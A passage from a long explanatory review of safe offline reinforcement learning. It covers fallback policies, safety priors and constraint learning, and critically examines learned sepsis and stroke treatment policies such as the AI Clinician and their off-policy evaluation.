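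In five simulated tasks, the team trained each fallback under slightly wrong physics and then let the agent learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five, and matched or beat every other method that did the same. Averaged over five repetitions on the real race car, its final reward was about twice the fallback's, and its cost during training stayed within the limit. A fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving also worked on the car.

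A good fallback helps with learning as well as safety. In another simulated task, the team compared SOOPER with an earlier method, SAILR, and gave SAILR a backup that only braked. Braking kept the agent within the limit but slowed its learning, and agents that had to learn the task from scratch failed to master it in 200 episodes.

These experiments don't test a fallback learned from people. A policy trained in a simulator produced the ten minutes of driving, and the team designed its fallbacks to be cautious. SOOPER remained safe when the team added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum command, and the researchers attribute this to the fallback being conservative enough.

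### If the fallback is unsafe

Suppose the budget is 10 and a fallback cloned from human records has an expected cost of 14. If the agent estimates that cost correctly, the expected total exceeds the budget only when no action passes the test at the first step, because the fallback then runs from the beginning. Each test includes the cost of handing over afterward, so once an action has passed, a later handover keeps the expected total below 10. Without its assumption about the fallback, the proof still guarantees that the expected cost is at most the budget or the fallback's own cost, whichever is larger. Developers could also spot the problem before training, because the estimated cost at the starting point would exceed the budget.

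An unsafe habit is more dangerous if the cost signal leaves it out. If developers count only collisions, or learn the costs from the same records, the fallback's estimated cost might be 3 when its true cost is 14. The test would then let the agent continue in situations it should leave, and hand control to a policy with the same fault. The uncertainty penalty gives little protection, because the networks' predictions agree most closely in situations common in the records. The networks can also converge on a wrong model, like the cooling-plant network that ignored the controls, and a cloned fallback can be overconfident in situations the records don't contain.

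In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) cloned recorded behavior for a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. Only 48.9% of the clone's episodes were safe. They then used the same records to train a safety filter. When the clone's action would lead toward a collision, the filter changes it as little as possible. With the filter, 98.3% of episodes were safe, and the average reward rose from about 20 to 55.

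The filter relies on a barrier function, a number B(x) for each position x that is negative if the vehicle is heading for trouble. Let ℓ(x) be the present safety margin, which is negative inside the obstacle. Then

B(x) = the smaller of ℓ(x) and B(next position),

so B is the worst margin still ahead. The next position depends on what the vehicle does. If the researchers had simply averaged over the recorded actions, B would have reflected the skill of whoever produced them, and a position from which a prompt turn avoids the obstacle would have looked hopeless if most of the recorded vehicles turned late. They gave more weight to the recorded actions that turned out well.

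So unsafe records can still yield a much safer policy, but the researchers, not the records, defined the danger by specifying where the obstacle was. They also note that errors in the learned networks mean the filter has no formal guarantee.

### How often a safety prior has to be right

A prior can also protect an agent by vetoing individual actions. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, built one from tasks that an agent had already learned. Their method identifies actions that were bad whatever the goal, such as walking into a wall. When the agent picks an exploratory action that the prior scores below average for that situation, the method has probability ρ of replacing it with a better-scoring one.

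They define the correctness C of a prior as the probability that it avoids calling an action safe when the action is actually unsafe:

C = 1 − (unsafe actions called safe) / (all unsafe actions).

Let a situation offer A actions, of which U are unsafe. An agent exploring at random picks an unsafe one with probability U/A. The theorem states that the prior multiplies this probability by

1 − ρ(AC − U) / (A − U).

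With 10 actions, 2 of them unsafe, and ρ = 0.95, the value used in the team's grid-world tests, the results are as follows.

| Correctness of the prior | Multiplier | Share of exploratory actions that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 0 | 1.24 | 24.8% |

Even a perfect prior leaves some risk, because the prior is ignored 5% of the time to keep every action possible. Going from perfect to 90% correct more than triples the number of unsafe actions taken. A prior that is 20% correct is no better than none, since vetoing two of the ten actions at random would catch unsafe ones equally often. Below 20%, it is worse than having no prior. The formula assumes that the prior vetoes as many actions as are unsafe, so a prior that is 0% correct vetoes two harmless actions and leaves both unsafe ones among the remaining eight.

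Karimpanal and colleagues did not use human records, but the theorem shows how an unsafe human habit would weaken a prior. If people routinely took one of the two unsafe actions and a prior learned from them marked it as safe, correctness would be 0.5, and the prior would prevent only about a third of the unsafe exploration. Correctness also doesn't count false alarms, so a prior that marks soaking the burnt pan as unsafe scores no lower, although the agent will seldom discover that soaking works. The researchers treat false alarms as only slowing learning.

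In their experiments in a grid world with obstacles, the prior reduced collisions and improved learning. García and Fernández's method, which relies on a known safe policy and distance from familiar situations, started slightly better but was too cautious and hardly improved afterward. A prior can also go out of date. When the team added or removed some obstacles, the old prior was still a useful starting point for learning a new one. When they moved most of the obstacles two squares up and to the right, the old prior made the start slightly worse.

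### Asking people about danger before meeting it

Vetoes and fallbacks are limited to the knowledge built into them. An agent that avoids a hazard collects no examples of it, so its model of that area remains a guess. If the agent later starts from a different place, it may have to cross the area where it has the least data.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tested a way around this. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the world behaves. It uses the model to invent short sequences of behavior and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. From the labels it learns a reward function, which the agent then uses to plan. The method looks for four kinds of sequence:

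- sequences on which its current reward models disagree
- sequences it expects to be very good, which may expose rewards given by mistake
- sequences it expects to be very bad, which supply examples of danger
- sequences unlike anything labeled so far

In the crash test, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square without entering a trap in the upper right. It trained from the lower-left corner, where it had little reason to go near the trap. The researchers then moved its starting point to the upper-right corner, so that the trap lay on the way to the goal.

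Unlike ReQueST, the two methods it was compared with could get labels only for situations the agent had reached in training. One followed the agent's current best guess and the other acted at random. Both seldom entered the trap, so they received almost no labels for it and did not learn to recognize any unsafe positions. Their reward models wrongly classified moving up and to the right, past the goal, as good behavior, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never crashed.

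The rewards and the planning method were the same, so the difference came from which situations received labels. But Reddy and colleagues built this test to favor invented situations. Each situation was a point on a map, and the method could place that point anywhere. A program that knew the right answers gave the labels in place of a person. In a car-racing game with camera images, the method worked best when its sequences stayed realistic, because strange images are hard to interpret.

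The team trained the world model on random behavior, which can itself enter unsafe situations. They suggest that developers could use safe demonstrations and records of past failures, or use one round of random behavior for many later tasks.

A person shown an imagined scene of a robot pouring bleach into vinegar can mark it as unsafe without anyone breathing chlorine gas. This works even if the model doesn't predict the gas, as long as the person knows some chemistry. Unsafe habits are harder to catch by asking people, because someone who always leaves the pan's handle over the edge of the stove may label that scene neutral.

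### Inferring limits from what experts did not do

Kim and colleagues used inverse constraint learning, which infers limits from the rewards that experts passed up, assuming that the experts otherwise earned as much reward as they could.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) poses this as a problem on a grid. Every square on a demonstrated path is safe. The method also generates other paths that it infers to be unsafe, then looks for a set of forbidden squares consistent with both kinds of path.

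Suppose a warehouse worker drives a cart the long way round to a shelf, although a shorter route crosses squares X and Y. If the worker wanted the shortest permitted route, then at least one of X and Y is forbidden. If another worker later drives across X, only Y can explain the detour. Nobody has driven across square Z, in a back corner, but it lies on no shorter route to anywhere, so it may be dangerous or merely unnecessary.

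*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) handles the ambiguity by classing a place as safe or unsafe only if every set of limits consistent with the demonstrations gives the same result. In the warehouse, X is classed as safe, Y as unsafe and Z as undecided. This reflects the evidence better than forbidding every unvisited square, but the agent still needs another source of information about Z.

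The conclusion about Y depends on knowing what the worker wanted. If the first worker took the long way to collect a tool, Y may be harmless. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) estimates the demonstrator's goal and the limits together, and looks for limits that several tasks share. It still assumes that people were doing nearly the best they could. If they had never noticed the shortcut, the method would treat it as forbidden. It would also classify a weak section of floor as safe if everyone drives over it and it has not yet given way.

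The most recent work also tries to avoid collecting unsafe data. Earlier methods generally needed exact equations for how the system moves, a simulator or real system to explore, or recordings of behavior that might break the rules. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They train a model of the system on these demonstrations, use it to generate nearby behavior that would have earned more reward, and treat that behavior as examples of breaking the rules.

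They combine this with a standard test from optimization, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. In the simplest case, where an expert chooses a single number u under a limit c(u) ≤ 0, the conditions require that

slope of reward at u = λ × slope of c at u,

where λ cannot be negative, and must be zero unless the expert is right at the limit. Suppose the expert drives a cart at 3 meters per second and the reward is −(u − 5)², which is highest at 5. At 3 the slope is 4, so going faster would have paid, and a limit must be holding the expert back. If the reward is −(u − 3)² instead, the slope at 3 is zero. The expert had no reason to go faster, and the demonstration gives no evidence about whether 4 would be dangerous. The same recorded speed supports opposite conclusions, depending on the reward.

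In simulation, Zhang and colleagues recovered the limits more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, and the policies trained with those limits were safer. But their expert demonstrations came from solving an optimization problem, so they were the best available within the limits, which human behavior seldom is. The main method also assumes the reward is known, and it generates alternatives only near the demonstrations, so it would leave square Z undecided.

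### Collecting data at the edge of the familiar

Some questions about unvisited places can only be settled by going there. To try to keep the risk tolerable, Roknilamouki and colleagues propose rewarding an agent for moving along the edge of familiar territory. The agent learns this behavior entirely in a simulator, and its policy stays fixed once it is deployed, so developers can test the exploration beforehand. They can then use the data the agent collects for another round of offline training.

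The method starts from a map U(s) of how unreliable the simulator is in each situation s, and a chosen level m that counts as the edge. Roknilamouki and colleagues add to the ordinary reward

α × (movement toward higher uncertainty) + β × (movement along the edge),

where α = tanh(m − U) and β = 1 − |tanh(m − U)|. The function tanh keeps both weights between −1 and 1. With m = 1, they work out as follows.

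| Uncertainty U | α | β | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.34 | draws the agent outward |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | moves it along the edge |
| 1.8 | −0.66 | 0.34 | pushes it back |

The β term prevents a failure that the researchers call parking. If the agent earns a reward just for being at the edge, it can go to one spot and stay there, collecting data only about that spot. Rewarding it for moving toward higher uncertainty does not help once it reaches the edge, because uncertainty is constant there and moving along the edge earns no reward.

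In the two-dimensional test, an agent rewarded for being at the edge did park there. With the new reward, the agent went from spending about 10% of its time near the edge to over 75% during training. It still reached its goal in nearly every run, and its unsafe moves fell to zero in all five repetitions. It typically used most of the 60 available steps to circle the uncertain area before heading for the goal.

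On a flat map, the agent can follow an edge in only two directions. A robot arm's state has many more dimensions, so the edge of its map is a surface with countless routes across it. The researchers warn that the agent might circle one loop and leave the rest unexplored. Their safety argument also requires the map never to understate the simulator's error. They acknowledge that the usual ways of estimating the map from data don't guarantee this without further calibration.

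The map measures how well the simulator predicts, not how much harm a mistake would do. Like evolutionary operation in chemical plants, the method assumes that the agent can recover from a small step outside what is familiar. If the records show a kitchen robot cleaning pans with vinegar on some days and with bleach on others, using both at once could look like a small step, even though mixing them releases toxic chlorine gas.

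## Sepsis: the AI Clinician and the doctors it learned from

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. To keep enough blood flowing to those organs, intensive care doctors decide every few hours how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can do harm. Guidelines leave the doses largely open, so practice varies a great deal, and hospital records contain many different choices and their outcomes. A program cannot explore by giving patients random doses, so researchers have applied offline reinforcement learning to these records.

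Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used this approach to build the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of both treatments. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. The method has five steps:

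1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods, and describe each period by 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age.
2. Sort the periods into 750 groups of similar ones, called states.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, the lowest being none, which gives 25 combinations.
4. Count how often patients who received each combination in each state moved on to each of the other states, to discharge or to death.
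5. Set a reward of +100 for a patient who is alive after 90 days and −100 for one who is not, and calculate which combination in each state leads to the highest expected reward.

The team did this 500 times, grouping the patients differently each time, and kept the policy with the best cautious estimate of performance on records held back from training.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients at the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's policy. The researchers estimated the value of that policy at 84.5 points and the doctors' at 56.9. A value of V corresponds roughly to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, so these estimates imply that about 8% of patients would die under the AI Clinician's policy and 22% under the doctors'. The actual death rate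 was 16.4%. The conversion is rough partly because the method gives slightly less weight to later survival.

The team also found that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate. This is weak evidence for the recommendations, because doctors may depart from the usual dose when a patient is doing badly, just as Box's operators raised the pressure when the reactor frothed.

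### Frequency as a stand-in for safety

With 750 states and 25 combinations, there are 18,750 possible pairs. Komorowski's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019), reports that the doctors never used 72.5% of them in the training data. The team also removed rare pairs, with a cutoff of fewer than five occurrences according to the 2018 paper, or five or fewer according to the thesis. The thesis reports that this left about 20% of the pairs, or an average of five combinations per state.

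Komorowski gives a statistical reason for the cutoff. In a simple maze, an agent can move only to a neighboring square, but an error in the data may show a jump straight to the exit, which the agent will then try to repeat. Hospital records can mislead an agent in the same way. If one gravely ill patient recovers unexpectedly, or someone enters a value wrongly, the dose that patient received looks like a cure.

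The researchers also described the cutoff as a safety measure. The 2018 paper calls it sensible to limit a program to known options when a bad policy could cause harm, and the thesis says the cutoff probably made the model safer and therefore more acceptable to patients and doctors.

Estimates are more reliable for common actions, but a common action may still be harmful. The cutoff removes any good treatment combination that doctors seldom tried and keeps any unsafe habit that appears often enough in the records. For example, leaving a patient with very low blood pressure untreated easily passes the cutoff because doctors often did it.

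### The 237 states where doctors seldom agreed

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the program's recommended action more than 5% of the time, and they offer this as evidence that the program chooses among actions doctors take fairly often.

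In the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time or less. The cutoff allows this because it requires five records of an action, regardless of how many records the state contains. Five records are 2.2% of the 226 in the median state, and would be 0.5% in a state with 1,000.

Some of these recommendations may be good treatments that most doctors overlooked, and others may be statistical accidents. Suppose a state has five permitted combinations, ten patients have received each one, and the true survival rate is 80% for all five. By chance, the highest of the five observed survival rates will average about 93%, and a program that picks the highest estimate will recommend that combination. Still other recommendations may look good because doctors reserved the rare dose for patients who were likely to recover, for reasons that the records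 don't contain.

The figure of 237 doesn't show which explanation applies or how many patients were in those states. The program's advice is also hardest to check in those states, because few patients there received the treatment it recommends.

### How weighted importance sampling works

Nobody had treated patients according to the AI Clinician's policy, so the team had to estimate its value by off-policy evaluation. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would do. Each patient's weight is the product, over every decision in the stay, of

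(new policy's probability of the recorded action) / (doctors' probability of that action).

The estimated value of the new policy is then

Σ (weight × outcome) / Σ weight.

In a simplified example, doctors decide only whether to give drugs to each of 100 patients. Sixty patients are mildly ill. Doctors give them no drugs, and 57 survive. The other 40 are severely ill. Doctors give drugs to 36 of them, and 22 survive. They leave the other four untreated, and one survives. Overall, 80% survive. The aim is to estimate how many would survive if nobody received drugs.

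If the records show how ill each patient was, the doctors' probability of giving no drugs is 1 for a mild case and 0.1 for a severe one. Each mild patient then has a weight of 1, and each untreated severe patient has a weight of 10. The estimate is (57 + 10) / (60 + 40), or 67%, so withholding drugs looks worse than what the doctors did. But only four untreated patients represent all 40 severe cases. If one more of the four had survived, the estimate would have been 77%.

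If the records don't show severity, every untreated patient has the same weight, and the estimate is 58/64, or 91%. Withholding drugs then looks better than the doctors' policy because most untreated patients didn't need drugs. Severity is a confounder here, and the result is a misread outcome. Recording severity would not help if the doctors had treated all 40 severe patients, because the data would include no untreated severe patients. The estimate would then be 57/60, or 95%.

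Real stays involve about 14 decisions on average, and the ratios multiply. The AI Clinician recommends exactly one action in each state, so a single disagreement by the doctor would reduce a patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, the team evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. If those 24 are equally likely, and the doctor was as likely to choose the recommended action as the one actually taken, a single disagreement still makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have.

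The estimate therefore rests mainly on patients whose doctors treated them almost exactly as the program would have. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which describes a later sepsis system, warns that such estimates vary widely when the learned policy differs a lot from the doctors'.

### The dispute over giving no drugs

A figure in the 2018 paper compared the doctors' policy with the AI Clinician's, a random policy and one that never gives either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the no-treatment policy scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 models. They found it implausible that leaving patients with sepsis untreated would be better on average, and suspected a fault in the patient model or in the score.

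Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy leaves out everyone who received a drug, so it covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's high score, because a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They also noted that the doctors' policy had the lowest score of the three, even though it is closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician's is.

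This explains the odd result, but it also implies that the score can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors. The argument about vasopressors rules out only the simplest form of the bias. Suppose some patients in a state respond to a moderate dose and others do not. Doctors keep the first group on that dose and give the second group more. A policy that always recommends the moderate dose is then scored on the patients who responded, even though it uses plenty of vasopressor. The team also used the score to choose among its 500 candidate policies, which favors those whose scores are too high.

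Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system and presented the record of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their agent advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single hand-picked case from a different model. The rebuilt version used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The objection is sound, and the example does not show what the AI Clinician would have recommended.

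However, they remarked that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours while raising the vasopressor dose little or not at all. They thought something outside the records probably explained this. An agent that learns from such a record has no access to the explanation and may learn that the dose was acceptable.

The critics had also asked for evidence that the patient model fitted the data, so the team simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, which closely matched the real rate of 22.5%. But this comparison tests the model only on the treatment that doctors gave. Similarly, the cooling-plant model that ignored its controls predicted well under the old rules.

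Another criticism concerned the four-hour periods, within which a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover. If a doctor gives a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, the average for the period may look normal, so the doctor seems to have given the drug to someone who didn't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, later found that policies trained with one-hour and two-hour periods performed best overall, although this finding also relied on off-policy evaluation.

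The critics showed that the score was unreliable, but they had not tested the AI Clinician itself, as its developers pointed out. Neither side had evidence about whether patients would live longer if doctors followed the system's advice.

### Counting hazardous choices

Members of the original team later took an approach that did not depend on estimating survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked experts to define four hazards, then counted how often the doctors and the program chose them. The definitions use mean arterial pressure, an average blood pressure measured in millimeters of mercury, and central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

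| Patient's condition | Choice labeled hazardous | Times the condition arose | Hazardous choices by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest level of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Arterial pressure 55 or less, with low venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (about 54%) |
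| Arterial pressure 75 or more, with high venous pressure and over 10 liters of accumulated fluid | Highest level of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

By these definitions, doctors gave little or no treatment at more than half of the points where blood pressure was very low. If the definitions are right, this habit is unsafe, and an agent limited to common actions could still learn it.

The researchers then trained a new version that lost 30 points for each hazardous choice. They found by trial and error that it took a penalty of 30 to change the policy. The totals cover 984,269 decision points in the training data.

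| Who chose the treatment | Hazardous choices | Change from the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 6.6% fewer |
| Version trained with penalties | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

The four counts for the doctors add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some choices may fall under two definitions, but such a round difference could also come from a misprint. Festor and colleagues' percentages fit the reported total.

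The original AI Clinician made about 93% as many hazardous choices as the doctors, and the new version still made 88% as many, even with penalties. One reason may be that the penalty was too small. If survival and death are still worth +100 and −100, a 30-point penalty equals a change of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The agent would accept the penalty whenever the records made the hazardous choice look better by more than that. The program also gives the same advice to everyone in a state, which may include patients both above and below a blood-pressure threshold.

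The penalties may not account for the whole improvement. The team trained the new version with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns directly from recorded decisions, whereas the 2018 system calculated its policy from a model of how patients move between states.

The paper's descriptions of the results also differ slightly. According to the abstract, the original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of the four situations, with no statistically significant difference in the other. In a later passage, its rate of hazardous choices is lower in all four. Both can be true if the difference in the remaining situation, low arterial and venous pressure, was too small to rule out chance. That situation arose only 661 times.

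The team again estimated the value of each policy from the records. The median estimate was 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the new version and 0 for the doctors. On the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives and 0 that half die, but 18.9% of patients in the Boston data used for the 2018 paper died within 90 days. The estimates are not believable as forecasts, and they add little to the hazard counts.

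### Whether the labels are right

A choice that breaks one of these rules may still have been good medicine. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to make the hazardous choice of leaving low blood pressure untreated when patients had less organ failure, were not sedated and had low lactate, a substance that tends to build up in the blood during shock. The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure because these patients were otherwise fairly well.

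Other patients may have been dying. The 2018 team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment by removing those who had received vasopressors, had stopped receiving them by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. This rule would miss a dying patient who never received a vasopressor. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some end-of-life patients remained, and that their records inflated the hazard counts and distorted what the program learned.

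High blood pressure can also be deliberate. After some kinds of bleeding around the brain, doctors raise it to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. The training records do not reliably identify such cases.

Wrong labels would affect the new version of the program as well as the count of hazardous choices. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably for patients whose low blood pressure doctors had left untreated. That helps if the doctors had missed a problem, but if they had judged that the patient was safe, the penalty teaches the program to recommend an unnecessary drug. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes after hazardous and safe choices, so the counts show how well each policy follows the experts' rules, not how many deaths it would prevent.

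### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for a similar fault in a model that learned to imitate doctors' doses from each patient's measurements, earlier treatment and outcome. They raised the lactate value in a patient's data in steps and kept everything else the same. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises, but the model's recommended treatment fell by about 15% before partly recovering at the most extreme values.

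Ren and Liao attribute this to end-of-life care. Patients with very high lactate are often dying, and doctors may stop vasopressors to make them comfortable. The records don't state the reason, so the model can learn that high lactate calls for less treatment. A second model, which left the earlier doses out of its inputs and used several other corrections, increased treatment by about 10% as lactate rose.

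The first model did better on the standard scores. Its errors in predicting doctors' doses were much smaller, and an off-policy estimate of its value was slightly higher, at 65.29 compared with 63.43. The test revealed a dangerous response that did not show up in these scores.

The cause is less certain. Ren and Liao did not retrain the first model without the end-of-life patients, and their data preparation followed the AI Clinician's, which was meant to exclude many of those patients. The model may also have relied too heavily on the previous dose, as the driving network did on the brake light. The second model differed from the first in too many ways to show which correction mattered.

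### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add another, vasopressin. The largest recent study concerns when to add it, which trials have not established. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, known as the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on those of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

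The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting it at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. This is a large departure from normal practice, but some doctors in the logs had started vasopressin early, so the researchers could compare outcomes.

Weighted importance sampling favored the policy. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's than when they did not (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This analysis adjusted for recorded differences between patients, including how their condition changed over time.

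An unrecorded difference could still explain the result. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. To judge how strong such a confounder would have to be, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √[R(R − 1)].

An odds ratio of 0.81 has the same strength as one of 1/0.81, or 1.23. Because deaths were common, the square root of 1.23 better approximates a risk ratio, which makes R about 1.11 and E about 1.46. A confounder could explain the whole association if, beyond everything the researchers had adjusted for, it were linked to both matching treatment and survival by risk ratios of about 1.46. Ratios of only about 1.27 would move the end of the confidence interval to 1. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have effects of that size. Researchers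 working on stroke have developed ways to allow for unrecorded severity during training.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. When the team reduced the weight given to later rewards, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The association was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour periods instead of one-hour ones, or weighted all parts of the reward equally. Two checks designed to reveal false associations found none. The evidence justifies a trial of earlier vasopressin, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say randomized trials must come before bedside use.

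Such sensitivity is common in this field. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis data set, in which the ranking of learning methods changed with the evaluation method and the problem setup. In some cases, a random policy scored higher than the learned ones.

### What doctors do with the advice

All these systems are meant to advise doctors, who could reject a dangerous recommendation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), using a mock hospital room with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six cases, two of them with unsafe advice. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior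 opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

The researchers had invented the advice, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Like the operators who checked DeepThermal's settings, doctors may be less likely to object to an unsafe dose that they often give themselves. Eye-tracking on 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but did not go back to the patient's chart or the monitor more often afterwards. They seem to have recognized the doses as wrong from what they already knew.

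In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used recommendations from a real model. Using weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients, they estimated a higher value for the model than for the doctors overall. The model's estimated value was lower than the doctors' for patients with many abnormal signs and for those whose possible treatments varied widely, though the difference could have been due to chance. These are the cases where doctors most want help.

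The team then gave 228 doctors written descriptions of up to six complex cases each, and a panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment. Doctors chose a treatment the panel considered optimal 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation from the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a better dose close to the recommended one.

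A third group of doctors saw only a list of treatments to avoid and chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than doctors who saw a recommendation. When the list wrongly included good treatments, doctors tended to avoid them. Wrongly ruling out an option can therefore keep it from being chosen even when a person makes the final decision.

### No randomized trial of patient outcomes

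After the 2018 paper, Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the team planned to try the AI Clinician in British hospitals. As of late 2026, no randomized trial has reported whether patients do better when doctors receive advice from a sepsis policy learned in this way. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to different kinds of advice, but no patients received the treatments the doctors chose. The researchers write that earlier evaluations either examined the program's output alone or measured whether clinicians accepted it.

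Newer systems still rely on records of past treatment. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) uses a language model to help choose treatment. Its main test set is 500 patients whom doctors had already treated, and it again estimates the new policy's value by off-policy evaluation.

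## Stroke: when hidden severity makes a learned treatment policy look good

Suppose doctors have a drug that does nothing, and they see 500 mildly ill patients and 500 severely ill ones. With or without the drug, 10% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe patients die. The doctors give the drug to 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones.

| Patients | Received the drug | Deaths | No drug | Deaths |
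|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

If a learner has severity data, it can compare similar patients and find that the drug makes no difference, but without that data it finds that the death rate is twice as high with the drug and rejects it. Rejecting this drug happens to be right, but the learner would reject a good drug for the same reason. If the drug halved the death rate in both severity groups, 85 of the 500 treated patients (17%) would die, which is still slightly higher than the death rate among untreated patients.

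Severity is the confounder here, as the impurity was in Box's reactor.

### A registry of 129,000 stroke admissions

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested whether offline reinforcement learning could improve on doctors' choice of antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, after a stroke caused by a blocked artery. Rhee works for JLK, a South Korean medical AI company. The data came from a registry of 129,033 admissions to 20 Korean hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients who were admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018 and had their disability recorded three months later.

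The policy chose among six options soon after admission and again at discharge. The most common at discharge was a pair of antiplatelet drugs (59% of patients). The others were an anticoagulant with a statin (16%), an antiplatelet with a statin (15%), none of these drugs (6%), an anticoagulant alone (2.5%) and an antiplatelet alone (1.7%).

The reward was based mainly on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Each point on the scale lowered the reward by one sixth, or about 0.167. Death carried a further penalty, and a score of 0 or 1 added a bonus.

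Rhee could not rely on importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's survival estimates. With patient weights w, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of patients if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single patient dominates. Here it was 94 out of 44,894. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network on the records to predict the total reward that a given policy would go on to earn.

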